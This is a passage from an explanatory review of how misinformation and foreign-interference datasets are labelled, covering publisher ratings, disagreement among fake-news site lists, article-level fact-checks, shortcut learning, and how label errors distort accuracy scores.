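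The recall of 0.92 depends on the even split between flagged and passed posts. In the full collection, the filter passes many more posts than it flags, so even a small share of misses lowers recall substantially. If it flags one post in ten, about the share that Schneider and colleagues allow for in planning the later steps, it would flag 100 of every 1,000 posts, 66 of them manipulative. If 6% of the 900 posts it passed were also manipulative, it would miss 54, and its recall would be 66/120, or 0.55. This estimate is rough because it rests on six missed posts, but the true recall is probably well below 0.92. The true precision may also be lower than 0.66 because the audit left out the ambiguous posts.

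A third of the flags were therefore wrong, despite the instruction not to flag normal criticism. One flagged post read, in German, "I'll only vote for you if #Remigration is included in your campaign platform." "Remigration" is a far-right slogan for sending large numbers of migrants back. The model flagged the post because the slogan matched the motif of a threatened national identity, while the human judge saw a private citizen stating an opinion. The same judge found the model's reasons coherent 95.5% of the time, so the model was mostly following its instructions. The disagreement was about whether the author was part of a campaign, which could not be determined from the post.

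Schneider and colleagues expect the grouping step to remove most false alarms, since the program discards posts that resemble few others. It discarded about 30% of the posts. But false alarms can remain when many people share an opinion. Thousands of voters who wanted remigration and said so in similar words would form a dense group, just as a coordinated network would. The audit covered only the filter, so it does not show whether the 41 groups contain fewer false alarms.

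The model sometimes used evidence about the source. It recognised rtde.media as an outlet of the Russian state broadcaster RT, although the prompt had not mentioned it, and flagged the post that linked to it. Many datasets use the publisher's reputation as a stand-in for intent, and here it gave the model information that the wording did not.

### Judging conduct instead of content

Governments and investigators who study foreign influence have increasingly turned from what a post says to how people spread it. The EU calls the problem foreign information manipulation and interference, or FIMI. Its diplomatic service, the EEAS, proposed a definition in a paper on terminology (EEAS, 2021) and still uses it on its web page *The threat landscape*. Under this definition, FIMI is a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that harms, or could harm, a society's values, procedures and political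 processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. The people behind it may or may not work for a state, and they can be proxies inside or outside the state's territory.

The definition of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) does not require the information to be false. According to an article by EUvsDisinfo, an EU-backed project that tracks Russian disinformation, anyone can produce disinformation, at home or abroad, while FIMI comes from foreign actors and analysts identify it mainly by observing behaviour. The EU's diplomatic service recorded 540 FIMI incidents in 2025, according to China Observers' *Europe's Awakening to the FIMI Challenge*.

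In Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign that Schneider and colleagues describe, two Russian companies built at least 17 copies of real sites, including those of the German newspaper *Bild* and the British *Guardian*. An investigator can establish that a site is a copy without checking its articles, and the site would still be deceptive if some of them were accurate.

Intent is still part of the definition, but the evidence for it is different. A labeller who reads one post has to guess the author's aim. An investigator who finds that one office created 300 accounts, all publishing the same text within a minute of each other, can rule out most innocent explanations. Coordination alone is not enough evidence of intent, since a trade union may ask its members to post the same message on the same day. But the union's members are real people who do not hide whom they act for, while a covert network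 depends on hiding it.

The definition is still hard to apply. Much lawful politics has the "potential" to harm somebody's idea of good values or procedures, so classification depends mostly on whether an activity is "manipulative" and "foreign". EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research group, offers investigators a checklist for deciding whether an incident is FIMI. The foreign actor comes first on the list, and the group warns that attribution is challenging. Proxies make it harder because, as EEAS points out, a state may finance and control them without any public link. Investigators may know that a network is fake without knowing who runs it.

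Of the test posts, this approach works best on the bribery story (E). The EU Code does not easily cover it, because the story is accurate. But a state is secretly running the network, and the accounts act together. If the state is foreign and the network could harm the country's politics, this is FIMI. If the network belongs to a rival faction in the minister's own government, the conduct is just as deceptive, but it is not FIMI because nobody foreign is involved.

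The approach does not cover the forged-ballots post (A) if one local person invented it and posted it under their own name, or the cropped screenshot (D) if a single user shared it to fool friends. A dataset that labelled only FIMI would treat both as harmless, and one that labelled only falsehood would miss the network behind the bribery story. A platform that wants to detect both FIMI and falsehood therefore needs a separate label for each, and a post can have either, both or neither.

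The FIMI label also applies to the network, not to the bribery story. A citizen who shares the article in good faith is not manipulating anyone, even though the text is identical to what the network posts. To recognise the network, a model needs data about the accounts, such as when they were created and which ones post together. A classifier trained on the story's text with a FIMI label would learn to flag stories about ministers who take bribes, including those by the reporters who uncovered the bribery.

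## Labelling the publisher instead of the article

An investigator can seldom tell from a single article about a corrupt minister why it was published, but can learn much more from several years of a site's output. Many researchers therefore judge the publisher once and give everything it publishes the same label, called a source-level label. This is usually also a proxy label, which records something easy to find out (the publisher's reputation) instead of what the researchers want to know (whether the article is misinformation).

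### Why researchers rate publishers

Researchers label the publisher mainly because it takes less time than labelling each article. *Tell Me Who Your Friends Are* (2021) used existing ratings to sort 52 news sites into reliable and unreliable ones, which gave it labels for 184,736 articles. Checking each article for half an hour, the most time Allen and colleagues allowed their fact-checkers, would have taken about 92,000 hours.

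Publisher labels are also available sooner than fact-checks. A platform's software decides whether to recommend a post soon after somebody publishes it, when the linked site already has a rating but no fact-checker has looked at the claim. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of the recommendation algorithm on X, uses publisher labels for this reason.

Some scholars would label the publisher even if checking articles took no effort. *Higher Ground?* (Bozarth, Saraf and Budak, 2020) quotes David Lazer, Matthew Baum and others, who wrote in 2018 that the defining element of fake news is "the intent and processes of the publisher". On this view, "Dewey Defeats Truman" was not fake news, because the *Chicago Tribune* had editors who tried to get the result right, but a true article on a site without such a process would still count as fake news. A classifier trained on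 these labels can learn, at best, which sites lack proper editing, so its output doesn't show whether an article is true.

### How the ratings work

NewsGuard, an American company, employs journalists who score news sites from 0 to 100 using nine criteria. These include whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion, according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*. That paper follows the usual practice of treating sites that score below 60 as unreliable. Five of the criteria concern credibility and four concern transparency, so a site can lose points even if its articles are accurate. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) points out that the scores do not measure the accuracy of individual articles. It uses them anyway, because judging posts by their content is hard to do at scale and open to manipulation.

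A small team of researchers and journalists runs Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), which rates a site's factual reporting on a ten-point scale. It also records political leaning and marks some sites as conspiracy or satire. MBFC's ratings are openly available, whereas NewsGuard charges for a subscription.

This difference in access has changed how some datasets define "unreliable". NELA-GT is a series of news collections with publisher labels. *NELA-GT-2018* (2019) included NewsGuard's ratings among several others. *NELA-GT-2019* (2020) dropped them because NewsGuard had changed its terms of service. *NELA-GT-2020* (2021) used only MBFC's ratings, partly because NewsGuard's were not free. A developer who trained the same model on the first and third editions would have used two definitions of "unreliable".

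### What the shortcut assumes

A publisher label gives everything on a site the same quality rating. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) defend the method in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* but admit that a site's content is rarely, if ever, uniform in quality. Poor sites often reprint Associated Press reports, and good ones make mistakes.

The method also needs a link to a publisher, which most posts lack. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) found that 8.7% of posts contained a link, and NewsGuard had rated the linked site for 16% of those. Publisher labels therefore covered about 1.4% of all posts. In the study of X, they covered about 2.2% of records. Low-credibility posts made up 0.82% of all records in that study but 37% of the labelled ones, so comparing such figures requires knowing which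 total each one uses.

The forged-ballots post (A) and "The government has sold out the country" (C) contain no link, so they would get no label. The daylight-tax story (D) would get one on the humour site's own page, and it could be labelled fake news, because some lists of fake news sites include satire. The cropped screenshot is the version likely to fool people, but it has no link and so would get no label. If the bribery story (E) came from a respected newspaper, it would count as credible however many covert accounts pushed it.

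Anyone using a list of bad sites must also decide how to treat sites that are not on it. Lin and colleagues turned one such list, the Iffy index, into ratings by giving 0 to every site on it and 1 to every other site. The site whatdoesitmean.com was not on the list, so it received a perfect 1, although MBFC rated it 0.11 on the same scale and a group of professional fact-checkers rated it 0.

### Five lists of fake news sites

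Bozarth and colleagues tested how much the choice of list matters. They collected five lists of fake news sites that other researchers had been using, often without any published account of how somebody had made them:

| List | How its makers compiled it | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Dot, a news site | Largely from earlier lists | 175 |
| PolitiFact | Sites widely shared on Facebook in the 2016 election | 327 |
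| Allcott and others | Merged five lists, including PolitiFact's | 673 |
| Zimdars and others | Scholars and librarians examined each site | 786 |
| MBFC | Staff examined each site | 1,183 |

Together the five lists contain 1,884 sites. About half of these appear on only one list, and 5.7% appear on all five. The 5.7% figure makes the agreement look lower than it is, because the Daily Dot's list is so short that at most 9.3% of the sites could have been on all five. About 107 sites are on all five lists, which is three-fifths of the Daily Dot's list.

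But some of the overlap comes from copying. Bozarth and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of sites on both by the number on at least one. The highest value, 0.48, was between the PolitiFact and Allcott lists. Given the lengths of those lists, about 324 of PolitiFact's 327 sites must also be on Allcott's, as one would expect if Allcott and others had merged PolitiFact's list into their own.

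Lists also change. The Daily Dot's list had 98 sites in late 2016, 25 in mid-2017 and later 175, and nobody explained the changes. By the time of the study, 69% of the sites on PolitiFact's list had gone offline, compared with 31% of MBFC's. Publishers can abandon a flagged domain name and start again under another, so a list may miss their new site.

### The same tweets, from 3% to 40% fake

To see what these differences do to a research finding, Bozarth and colleagues took tweets about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump from December 2015 to the end of 2016. About a million of them linked to a site on one of the lists. They also gathered three lists of traditional news sites, which made 15 combinations of one fake list and one traditional list. For each combination they calculated

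share of fake news = tweets linking to fake sites / (tweets linking to fake sites + tweets linking to traditional sites)

For the same tweets, the result ranged from under 3% to over 40%. Most of the difference came from sites of mixed quality, which publish accurate stories alongside false or doubtful ones. Without those sites, the range narrowed to between 1.3% and 20.1%. Mixed-quality sites also averaged more tweets, with 700 to 2,400 each depending on the list, compared with 150 to 660 for traditional outlets. The choice of list for traditional outlets made little difference to the result.

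This helps explain why some studies of the 2016 election reported a lot of fake news and others reported little. For the same reason, a sentence such as "30% of shared political news was fake" means little unless the writer says which list the study used and whether it included sites of mixed quality.

Other findings held whichever list was used. The share of fake news rose during the general election campaign with all 15 combinations. Fake sites always devoted more of their coverage than traditional sites to Clinton's emails (roughly 10% of their articles, about twice the traditional share) and less to the election contest. Longer lists produce higher counts, but a comparison of topics depends mainly on the kind of sites listed, which was similar across the lists.

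Trends outside the campaign were less robust. After the election, a third of the combinations showed a different trend from the majority in the fake share of tweets about Trump. Scandals seemed to raise the fake share when it was measured with Zimdars's list and lower it when it was measured with PolitiFact's. Bozarth and colleagues suggest running an analysis with two dissimilar lists, such as MBFC's and PolitiFact's, to see how much the results vary. They also warn that their evidence covers only two candidates in one election.

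Rogers (2020), in *The scale of Facebook's problem depends upon how 'fake news' is classified*, found a case in which the definition of fake news probably reverses a trend. Rogers repeated a well-known *BuzzFeed News* analysis of the most popular election stories on Facebook. In early 2016, the ratio of engagement with fake news to engagement with mainstream news was 1 to 4. In early 2020 it was 1 to 3.5 if hyperpartisan sites counted as fake, a slight increase, and 1 to 9 if only impostor and conspiracy sites counted. The narrow definition would have changed the 2016 figure much less, because the leading fake sources in early 2016 were already mostly impostor or conspiracy sites, so under that definition the problem would have shrunk.

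Labelling publishers can also miss false stories on reputable sites. The most popular false story in that part of 2016 claimed that Trump had sent his own plane to fetch 200 stranded marines. A site that Rogers describes as reputable published it by mistake.

### Where to cut a publisher's score

Researchers who all use NewsGuard can still disagree about which sites are unreliable, because they cut its scale in different places:

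| Study | Unreliable | Reliable | A site that scores 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Current engagement with unreliable sites* | Below 60 | 60 or more | Unreliable |
| *A longitudinal analysis* (Bluesky) | 30 or lower | Above 60 | Neither |
| *Tell Me Who Your Friends Are* | Below 40, or on another list of bad sites | Above 90 | Left out, unless on the other list |

Fox News scored 57 in September 2022 and Breitbart scored 50, so the Bluesky study's rule would exclude two of the best-known sites that count as unreliable under the usual rule. This removes the hardest cases, as MALINT does by excluding disputed articles.

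In *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) examined how NewsGuard's ratings had changed since 2019. They found the scores fairly stable from 2022 onwards but warned against turning them into yes-or-no labels. Their conference slides, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025), give an example from research on links shared by American politicians. Yes-or-no labels could produce a spike in "untrustworthy" links from Republicans after 2020, depending on the database version used, while the full scores gave stable results.

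Suppose that a tenth of all links go to one popular site, and NewsGuard lowers its score from 61 to 58, below the cut-off for "untrustworthy". The average score of all links falls by 0.3 points, but the share of untrustworthy links rises by ten percentage points, even though nobody has changed what they share. Lühring and colleagues therefore recommend using the full scores. But a yes-or-no classifier still needs a cut-off, and a re-rating like this one would reverse the label on every article from that site.

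A single cut-off also works differently in different countries. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025), an account of the study by Lühring's institute, reports average scores of 77 in Germany and 57 in the United States, which puts the average American score below the usual cut-off. The researchers think bias against conservative outlets is unlikely to explain the low American scores, and point to the many small partisan sites that lack editorial standards.

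### 706 articles labelled one by one

None of this shows whether a publisher's label fits its articles, but Park, Mergerson and colleagues (2023) tested that directly in *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*. They began with 102,000 articles from NELA-GT-2018 and classified the publishers by credibility, using NewsGuard's ratings, and by political leaning, using a *BuzzFeed* list. They drew 250 articles from each combination of leaning (left or right) and rating (good or bad). All the articles dated from the first ten days of February 2018. The researchers excluded satirical sites and sites with a focus outside the United States.

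A journalism professor and two doctoral students, one of them a former fact-checker, practised labelling together in four rounds. On a test of 110 articles, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.91 for political leaning and 0.73 for credibility. The two students then divided the 1,000 articles between them and checked the claims in each against fact-checking sites, official documents and reports in reputable newspapers. Using newspaper reports still relies on publishers' reputations, but only as evidence about a claim.

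They dropped articles that were not about American politics, had no clear leaning or could not be verified, which left 706. Of these, 516 were mostly true, 169 were a mix of true and false, and 21 were mostly false. Park and colleagues merged the last two groups into a single "false" class. A misleading headline, or one major claim that was exaggerated or out of context, could put an article in the mixed group, so the "false" class includes much that is only misleading.

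They could compare both kinds of label for 662 of the articles. The other 44 came from CNN and NPR, which the *BuzzFeed* list treats as centrist.

| | Article false | Article true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher rated unreliable | 118 | 250 | 368 |
| Publisher rated reliable | 72 | 222 | 294 |
| Total | 190 | 472 | 662 |

The two kinds of label match on 340 articles, or 51%. In Rutgers University's *Rutgers Researchers Find Flaws in Using Source Reputation*, Lauren Feldman, one of the researchers, compares the method to flipping a coin. Cohen's kappa is only 0.07 on these figures, which supports the comparison. Adding the CNN and NPR articles, all of them true and from well-rated publishers, would raise the match to only 54%.

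A model that learned the publisher labels perfectly would score 100% on a test set labelled in the same way. Scored against the article labels, it would have a precision of 118/368 (0.32), a recall of 118/190 (0.62) and an F1 of 0.42. A program that called every article false would have a slightly higher F1, at 0.45.

The publishers differ widely:

| Publisher | Publisher label | Articles | Share false |
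|---|---|---|---|
| FrontPage Magazine | Unreliable | 23 | 78% |
| Palmer Report | Unreliable | 63 | 75% |
| Infowars | Unreliable | 43 | 30% |
| Breitbart | Unreliable | 80 | 23% |
| Shareblue | Unreliable | 62 | 11% |
| NewsBusters | Reliable | 79 | 41% |
| National Review | Reliable | 37 | 24% |
| Salon | Reliable | 76 | 5% |

Labelling by publisher works for FrontPage Magazine, Palmer Report and Salon. It fails badly for NewsBusters, which is labelled reliable but whose articles were false more often than those of Infowars, a conspiracy site. Individual publishers also affect the totals considerably. Without Palmer Report, 23% of the articles from unreliable publishers are false, about the same as the 24% from reliable ones. Without NewsBusters as well, the reliable publishers' share drops to 19%.

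These results probably understate how well publisher labels work in general. Most of the publishers are partisan outlets that write about real events, but the labels should fit better in a collection of hoax sites and news agencies. However, a detector of political disinformation would need the most help with partisan outlets.

Publisher labels did much better on political leaning, matching the article labels for 631 of the 662 articles, or 95%. The comparison left out neutral articles and centrist sites, so that figure applies only to partisan publishers. *Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) studied the political appeal of news stories to the people who share them, and found that ratings of whole publishers can misdescribe individual stories, especially those from moderate outlets.

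### A detector trained on article labels

Park and colleagues then trained a detector on the article labels. The detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It classified articles using features that experts had chosen, such as the number of question marks, emotional words and words for political groups. The team trained it on 80% of the articles, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results of 100 such runs.

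| | Detector's accuracy | Always answering "true" |
|---|---|---|
| All articles | 74.5% | 73.1% |
| Left-leaning | 81.5% | 80.3% |
| Right-leaning | 65.9% | 64.0% |

Park and colleagues describe 74.5% as noticeably better than a baseline of 58.9%, which they say is the score for always choosing the more common class. But 516 of the 706 articles were true, so always choosing "true" would score 73.1%, and the detector's advantage is between one and two points.

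The right-hand column also accounts for nearly all of the gap in accuracy between left-leaning and right-leaning articles. The labellers judged 36% of the right-leaning articles false and 20% of the left-leaning ones, so a program that ignored the text would show a gap of 16 points, about the same as the detector's. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to judge whether a detector treats political sides fairly.

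An earlier study by some of the same researchers used the same features and kind of model with publisher labels, and reported an accuracy of 87.85%. Park and colleagues suggest that publisher labels are easier to learn because a model can recognise a site's style without detecting whether its articles are true. This is plausible, but the two figures come from different sets of articles, so the fall from 88% to 75% doesn't measure the effect of the labels. Measuring it would require training the same kind of model on the same articles with each kind of label, then testing it on publishers it had not seen.

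### How far rating organisations agree

The usual defence of publisher labels is that experts who rate sites independently reach similar results. Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 sites in total. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, and most were strong. Lin and colleagues argue that earlier studies found less agreement partly because, like Bozarth and colleagues, they counted how many sites two lists had in common. A site can be missing from a list because nobody has examined it, so its absence doesn't necessarily mean that the raters disagree.

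*Social media sharing by political elites* (2022) reports even closer agreement, with an alpha of 0.84 between NewsGuard and a separate database drawn from academic and journalistic sources on whether a site was untrustworthy. The comparison covers only the 1,677 sites that both had rated. The separate database classed 37% of those sites as untrustworthy, compared with 50% of the 3,090 sites that NewsGuard had not rated. The alpha therefore doesn't measure how much a researcher would miss by using only one database.

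Nor are all the sets fully independent. Iffy+, the list of low-credibility sites in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, draws partly on MBFC's ratings.

Agreement on the order of sites can still produce different labels. Lin and colleagues put all the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Site | NewsGuard | MBFC | Ad Fontes Media | Professional fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
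| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Common Dreams | Not published | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

All four sets of ratings place Fox News near the middle, but a cut-off of 0.60 classes it as reliable under Ad Fontes's ratings and unreliable under the other three. The same cut-off classes 80% of the sites in the fact-checkers' set as low quality and 29% of those in Ad Fontes's, partly because the two rated different sites. For Common Dreams, a progressive site, the experts disagree about the rating itself.

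Lin and colleagues offer a combined score as a remedy. They estimated the missing ratings statistically and extracted the single dimension that best summarises all the sets, which accounts for 68% of the variation. This reduces the effect of a bias peculiar to one organisation, though a bias they all share would remain. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* combines lists more simply. For example, it gives 0.85 to sites that a Finnish study called "real news" and 0.15 to those the study called "disinformation". The results therefore depend on how someone chose to convert categories into numbers.

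Language models show the same pattern, agreeing more on the extremes and less on the middle. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) asked three models from 2024 to rate news sites. They agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. But of the sites MBFC rates "medium", GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable and Llama 3.1 called 66% unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash was more evenly divided.

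### Good summaries, poor guides to one article

Rating organisations can agree about a publisher while its label fits few of its articles, because a rating summarises many articles. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, worked in the opposite direction from most researchers and tried to predict a publisher's rating from its articles. They used 25,141 articles from 300 sites and proceeded in three steps:

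1. Llama 3.3 compared each article with Google search results and called it factual, mixed or misleading. It did not receive the site's name.
2. A program added up the three kinds for each site. In one version, recent articles counted for more. An article from the latest year had a weight of 1, one from the year before had 1/2, and one from the year before that had 1/3.
3. A decision tree used the totals to predict which of MBFC's five levels of factual reporting the site had.

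With the weights, accuracy rose from 90% to 95% and macro-F1 from 0.71 to 0.80. MBFC's ratings thus correspond closely to what the sites publish, at least as a language model judges it. Macro-F1 was lower than accuracy because the program was less reliable on the rarer levels.

This is compatible with Park and colleagues' results. Suppose 30% of one publisher's articles are false and 5% of another's. An investigator who read 84 articles from each, the average number per site in Eldifrawi and colleagues' collection, would hardly ever confuse the two. But the label "unreliable" would still be wrong for 70% of the first publisher's articles.

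Publisher labels suit questions about publishers. DeVerna and colleagues used NewsGuard's scores to judge the sites that language models cite, where a reader mainly wants to know whether the model relies on reputable sources. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* used one set of site ratings to compare seven social media platforms. A mistake in a site's rating would affect every platform that carried its links, so it would distort the comparison less than it would distort an estimate for one platform.

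Comparisons of false content are riskier. Suppose one party's supporters take half of their political links from publishers with bad ratings, and another party's supporters take a tenth. The publisher labels would show a fivefold difference. But if 32% of articles from unreliable publishers and 24% from reliable ones were false, as Park and colleagues found, 28% of the first group's links and 25% of the second's would lead to false articles. The gap would be wider if the second group read mainly news agencies, but the publisher labels wouldn't show how much wider.

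### Accurate articles in misleading posts

Labelling every article separately would not catch everything either, because people can use an accurate article to mislead. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues (2025) studied articles from reliable publishers that the same American Twitter users tended to share alongside material from unreliable ones between May 2018 and November 2021. These articles were significantly more likely than others from the same publishers to contain storylines found in misinformation. The themes included doubts about vaccines, exaggerated crime and distrust of politics, according to the University of Maryland's *Misinformation spreaders reframe news from reputable sources to support false claims*.

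Goel and colleagues interpret this as users borrowing the credibility of mainstream news to support misleading claims, and they think this practice may be far more common than linking to unreliable sites. The pattern fits that interpretation but does not establish what any one user meant by sharing an article. Some probably just found the story interesting.

The murder post (B) could easily be such a case. Its author might link to a local newspaper's report that gives the actual numbers. A dataset that labels posts by publisher would mark the post as credible because the newspaper is credible, and a fact-checker who examined the report would find it accurate. The post would still mislead anyone who read "50 per cent" and did not open the report.

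## How the choice of labels changes what a model learns

A model trained on posts that link to that newspaper report will learn to recognise respectable newspapers if each post's label is the newspaper's rating. If a fact-checker judges each post instead, the same model has some chance of learning that a percentage without a total is a warning sign.

The model is trained on labelled examples, not on the labellers' definition, so it will use any feature that correlates with the label. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in one dataset but has little to do with the concept.

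### Publishers, dates and words as shortcuts

ISOT, a popular collection of 44,898 news articles, contains an extreme shortcut. All of its real news comes from the Reuters news agency, and its fake news comes from a range of other sites. Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, trained copies of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on ISOT and on three other collections. One of these came from the data-science site Kaggle. FakeNewsNet consists largely of entertainment news, and NELA-GT-2019 has publisher labels. They then tested each copy on several collections, with these macro-F1 scores:

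| Trained on | Tested on Kaggle | Tested on FakeNewsNet | Tested on ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 0.631 | 0.437 | 0.816 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.462 | 0.768 | 0.482 |
| ISOT | 0.354 | 0.224 | 0.999 |
| NELA-GT-2019 | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.961 |

The ISOT model was almost perfect on ISOT but did poorly on the Kaggle and FakeNewsNet articles. Its accuracy on Kaggle was 0.548. A program that gave every article the same label and was right 54.8% of the time would have a macro-F1 of 0.354. On FakeNewsNet, where a quarter of the articles are fake, the model's accuracy was 0.285. It had probably learned to recognise Reuters copy and called nearly everything else fake.

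The date of a post can also be a shortcut. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Datasets* (Thibault, Peloquin-Skulski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the guide discussed above, catalogued 75 datasets and examined the 36 that consist of short claims. In seven collections of tweets, the researchers trained a simple program on only the first three digits of each tweet's ID number, which reflect when the tweet was posted. Its F1 was 0.965 on the Twitter16 dataset and 0.832 on Twitter15. This can happen when a dataset's builders collect false rumours from some weeks and true ones from others. Most of the 13 datasets that the researchers could test for dates had no serious problem of this kind, but most of the 36 recorded no dates.

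Thibault and colleagues ran a similar test on 26 datasets, giving a program only the 40 most frequent words in each. It had a macro-F1 of 0.82 on IFND, a set of Indian news claims, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. It scored 0.67 on TruthSeeker2023, where tweets that named a politician were nearly always false. Tweets in that dataset that mentioned "vaccines" or "michigan" were consistently false, and those that mentioned "marijuana" or "terrorism" were always true. On LIAR, the program did no better than guessing. This suggests that LIAR's most common words are not enough to predict its labels, but 40 words are too few to reveal subtler shortcuts such as a speaker's style.

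Some datasets use a different procedure to build each category, so a model can separate the categories by recognising the procedure instead of learning what makes a claim false. CoAID, a collection about Covid-19, takes its true claims from sources its builders considered reliable and its false claims from experts' judgements. COVID-Fact uses true claims supplied by people and false claims generated by a program.

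Even if every label were correct, a model could lower its training error by treating Republican-sounding claims as more doubtful. Thibault and colleagues had language models estimate the political leaning of the claims in these datasets. They found that 19% of the false claims leaned Republican and 9% leaned Democratic, compared with 10% and 12% of the true claims.

### Wider definitions and inconsistent labels

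Widening a definition changes which examples count as positive (the ones the model is supposed to find) and how many there are. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 posts state something false, and that another 140 are accurate but misleading, like the murder post (B). A detector flags 72 posts: 54 false ones, 10 misleading ones and 8 that are neither. Its scores depend on the definition in the test:

| Definition | Positive posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
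|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| False or misleading | 200 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

Both rows use the same detector and the same posts. Under the wider definition, precision rises because two kinds of flagged posts now count as correct, while recall falls sharply because the detector was not designed to detect most of the new positives.

If the developer retrains the detector, the effect of the 140 misleading posts depends on the definition. Under the narrow definition, they are negative examples, so the detector learns not to flag posts like the murder post. Under the wide one, they make up 70% of the positive examples, so the detector learns mostly to recognize slanted framing and may get worse at spotting a neutrally worded fabrication such as the forged-ballots post (A).

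When labellers disagree about similar posts, a small change in their labels can change how the model classifies all of them. Suppose 100 training posts resemble the murder post, and labellers called 60 misleading and 40 credible because they had different readers in mind. Under the usual training objective, the model does best by giving each of these posts a probability of about 0.6 of being misleading. With a cut-off of 0.5, it flags them all. If a slightly different team had called only 48 misleading, the model would flag none.

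More data helps if the labellers' inconsistency is random, because the model's estimate settles near the proportion of a large group of labellers who would apply the label. If the labellers share a mistake, more data makes the model more confident in the same wrong answer.

### Scores against imperfect labels

Errors in the test labels also distort the score. Let *a* be the share of posts on which the model is right about the intended concept, and *q* the share on which the test labels are right. With two categories, the model matches the label when both are right or when both are wrong, since two wrong answers must be the same answer. If the model's errors are independent of the labellers' errors, then

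measured accuracy = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

A model that is right 95% of the time would score 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77 when tested against labels that are right 80% of the time. A perfect model would score only 0.80. The labels also shrink the differences between models. A model that is right 85% of the time would score 0.71, so a ten-point difference in real accuracy becomes six points on the test.

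The distortion runs the other way when the model shares the labellers' errors. Take 1,000 posts of which 200 have wrong labels:

| Model's errors | Right about the concept | Errors on the 200 mislabelled posts | Errors on the other 800 | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the labellers' | 95% | 10 | 40 | 0.77 |
| Independent of the labellers' | 85% | 30 | 120 | 0.71 |
| Mostly the same as the labellers' | 85% | 120 | 30 | 0.89 |
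| Identical to the labellers' | 80% | 200 | 0 | 1.00 |

The least accurate of the four models gets a perfect score. This is a realistic danger because developers usually take the training and test examples from the same labelled collection, so a model that has learned the labellers' mistakes is marked correct when it repeats them. On the publisher labels that Park and colleagues checked, a model that classified every article correctly would score only 51%, while one that had memorised the publishers could score 100%.

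The formula gives a partial check on whether a model has learned the labellers' errors. If the model's errors are independent of theirs, it cannot score above *q*. A model that scores 0.89 on labels that are 80% right must therefore share some of the labellers' errors, unless the test set is so small that luck could explain the score.

### Allowing for disagreement

If researchers can estimate *q*, they can work backwards from a measured score to the model's real accuracy:

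*a* = (measured accuracy + *q* − 1) / (2*q* − 1)

For the excellent model this gives (0.77 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.95. Researchers can estimate *q* by having experts recheck a sample, or from how often two labellers agree. If both labellers are right with probability *q* and make independent errors, they agree on *q*² + (1 − *q*)² of the posts. Raw agreement of 0.80, as in the earlier kappa example, then implies that each labeller is right about 89% of the time.

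Both steps assume independent errors, which is often untrue. Two people who learned the same guidelines will tend to misread the same posts, so their agreement overstates *q*. The correction is also unstable when the labels are poor. As *q* approaches 0.5, the denominator approaches zero, so a small change in the measured score produces a large change in the estimate.

Another method is to compare the model with each labeller separately and check whether it agrees with them as often as they agree with one another. The best Hebrew model in Goldin and colleagues' tests met this standard. The method does not require deciding which answer is right, but it cannot distinguish a model that has learned the concept from one that has learned a habit the labellers share.

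Researchers can also keep the split between labellers instead of choosing a single answer. Three of seven people thought the sarcastic tweet about Nazis aimed to delegitimise an opponent, two chose a second purpose and two chose a third. With a majority label, a model gets full credit for being certain of the most popular answer. If the score were based on the split, a model would do best by giving the three purposes probabilities of 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29. But this also rewards a model for reproducing people's misreadings. If two of the seven missed the sarcasm, 0.29 of the ideal model's probability would reflect their mistake.

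### Models that explain their answers

Accuracy and F1 are especially misleading for comparing trained classifiers with generative models, which write out an answer. A trained classifier can learn the shortcuts and labelling errors in its dataset, which a general-purpose model given only a prompt mostly cannot do. GPT-4 had an F1 of about 0.5 on Twitter16 in Thibault and colleagues' tests, far below the F1 of a program that reads only three digits of an ID number and does no fact-checking.

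A generative model can also give a valid answer that conflicts with the label. Asked about the claim "Vietnam is a place", one system objected that Vietnam is not just a place but a country, and the scoring counted this as an error. On MM-COVID, a set of Covid-19 claims, two reviewers agreed that GPT-4's reasoning was valid in 39 of 70 answers that disagreed with the label and invalid in three. On FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, they agreed that it was valid in 38 of 100 such answers and invalid in 34.

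Reviewers found that 55% of the model answers that disagreed with LIAR-New's labels rested on valid reasoning. At that rate, a model that matches the labels on 70 of 100 claims would give about 86 defensible answers. Thibault and colleagues conclude that the usual scores give a reasonable lower limit on performance but a very poor upper limit. They therefore want large and repeated differences before anyone ranks two generative systems by accuracy.

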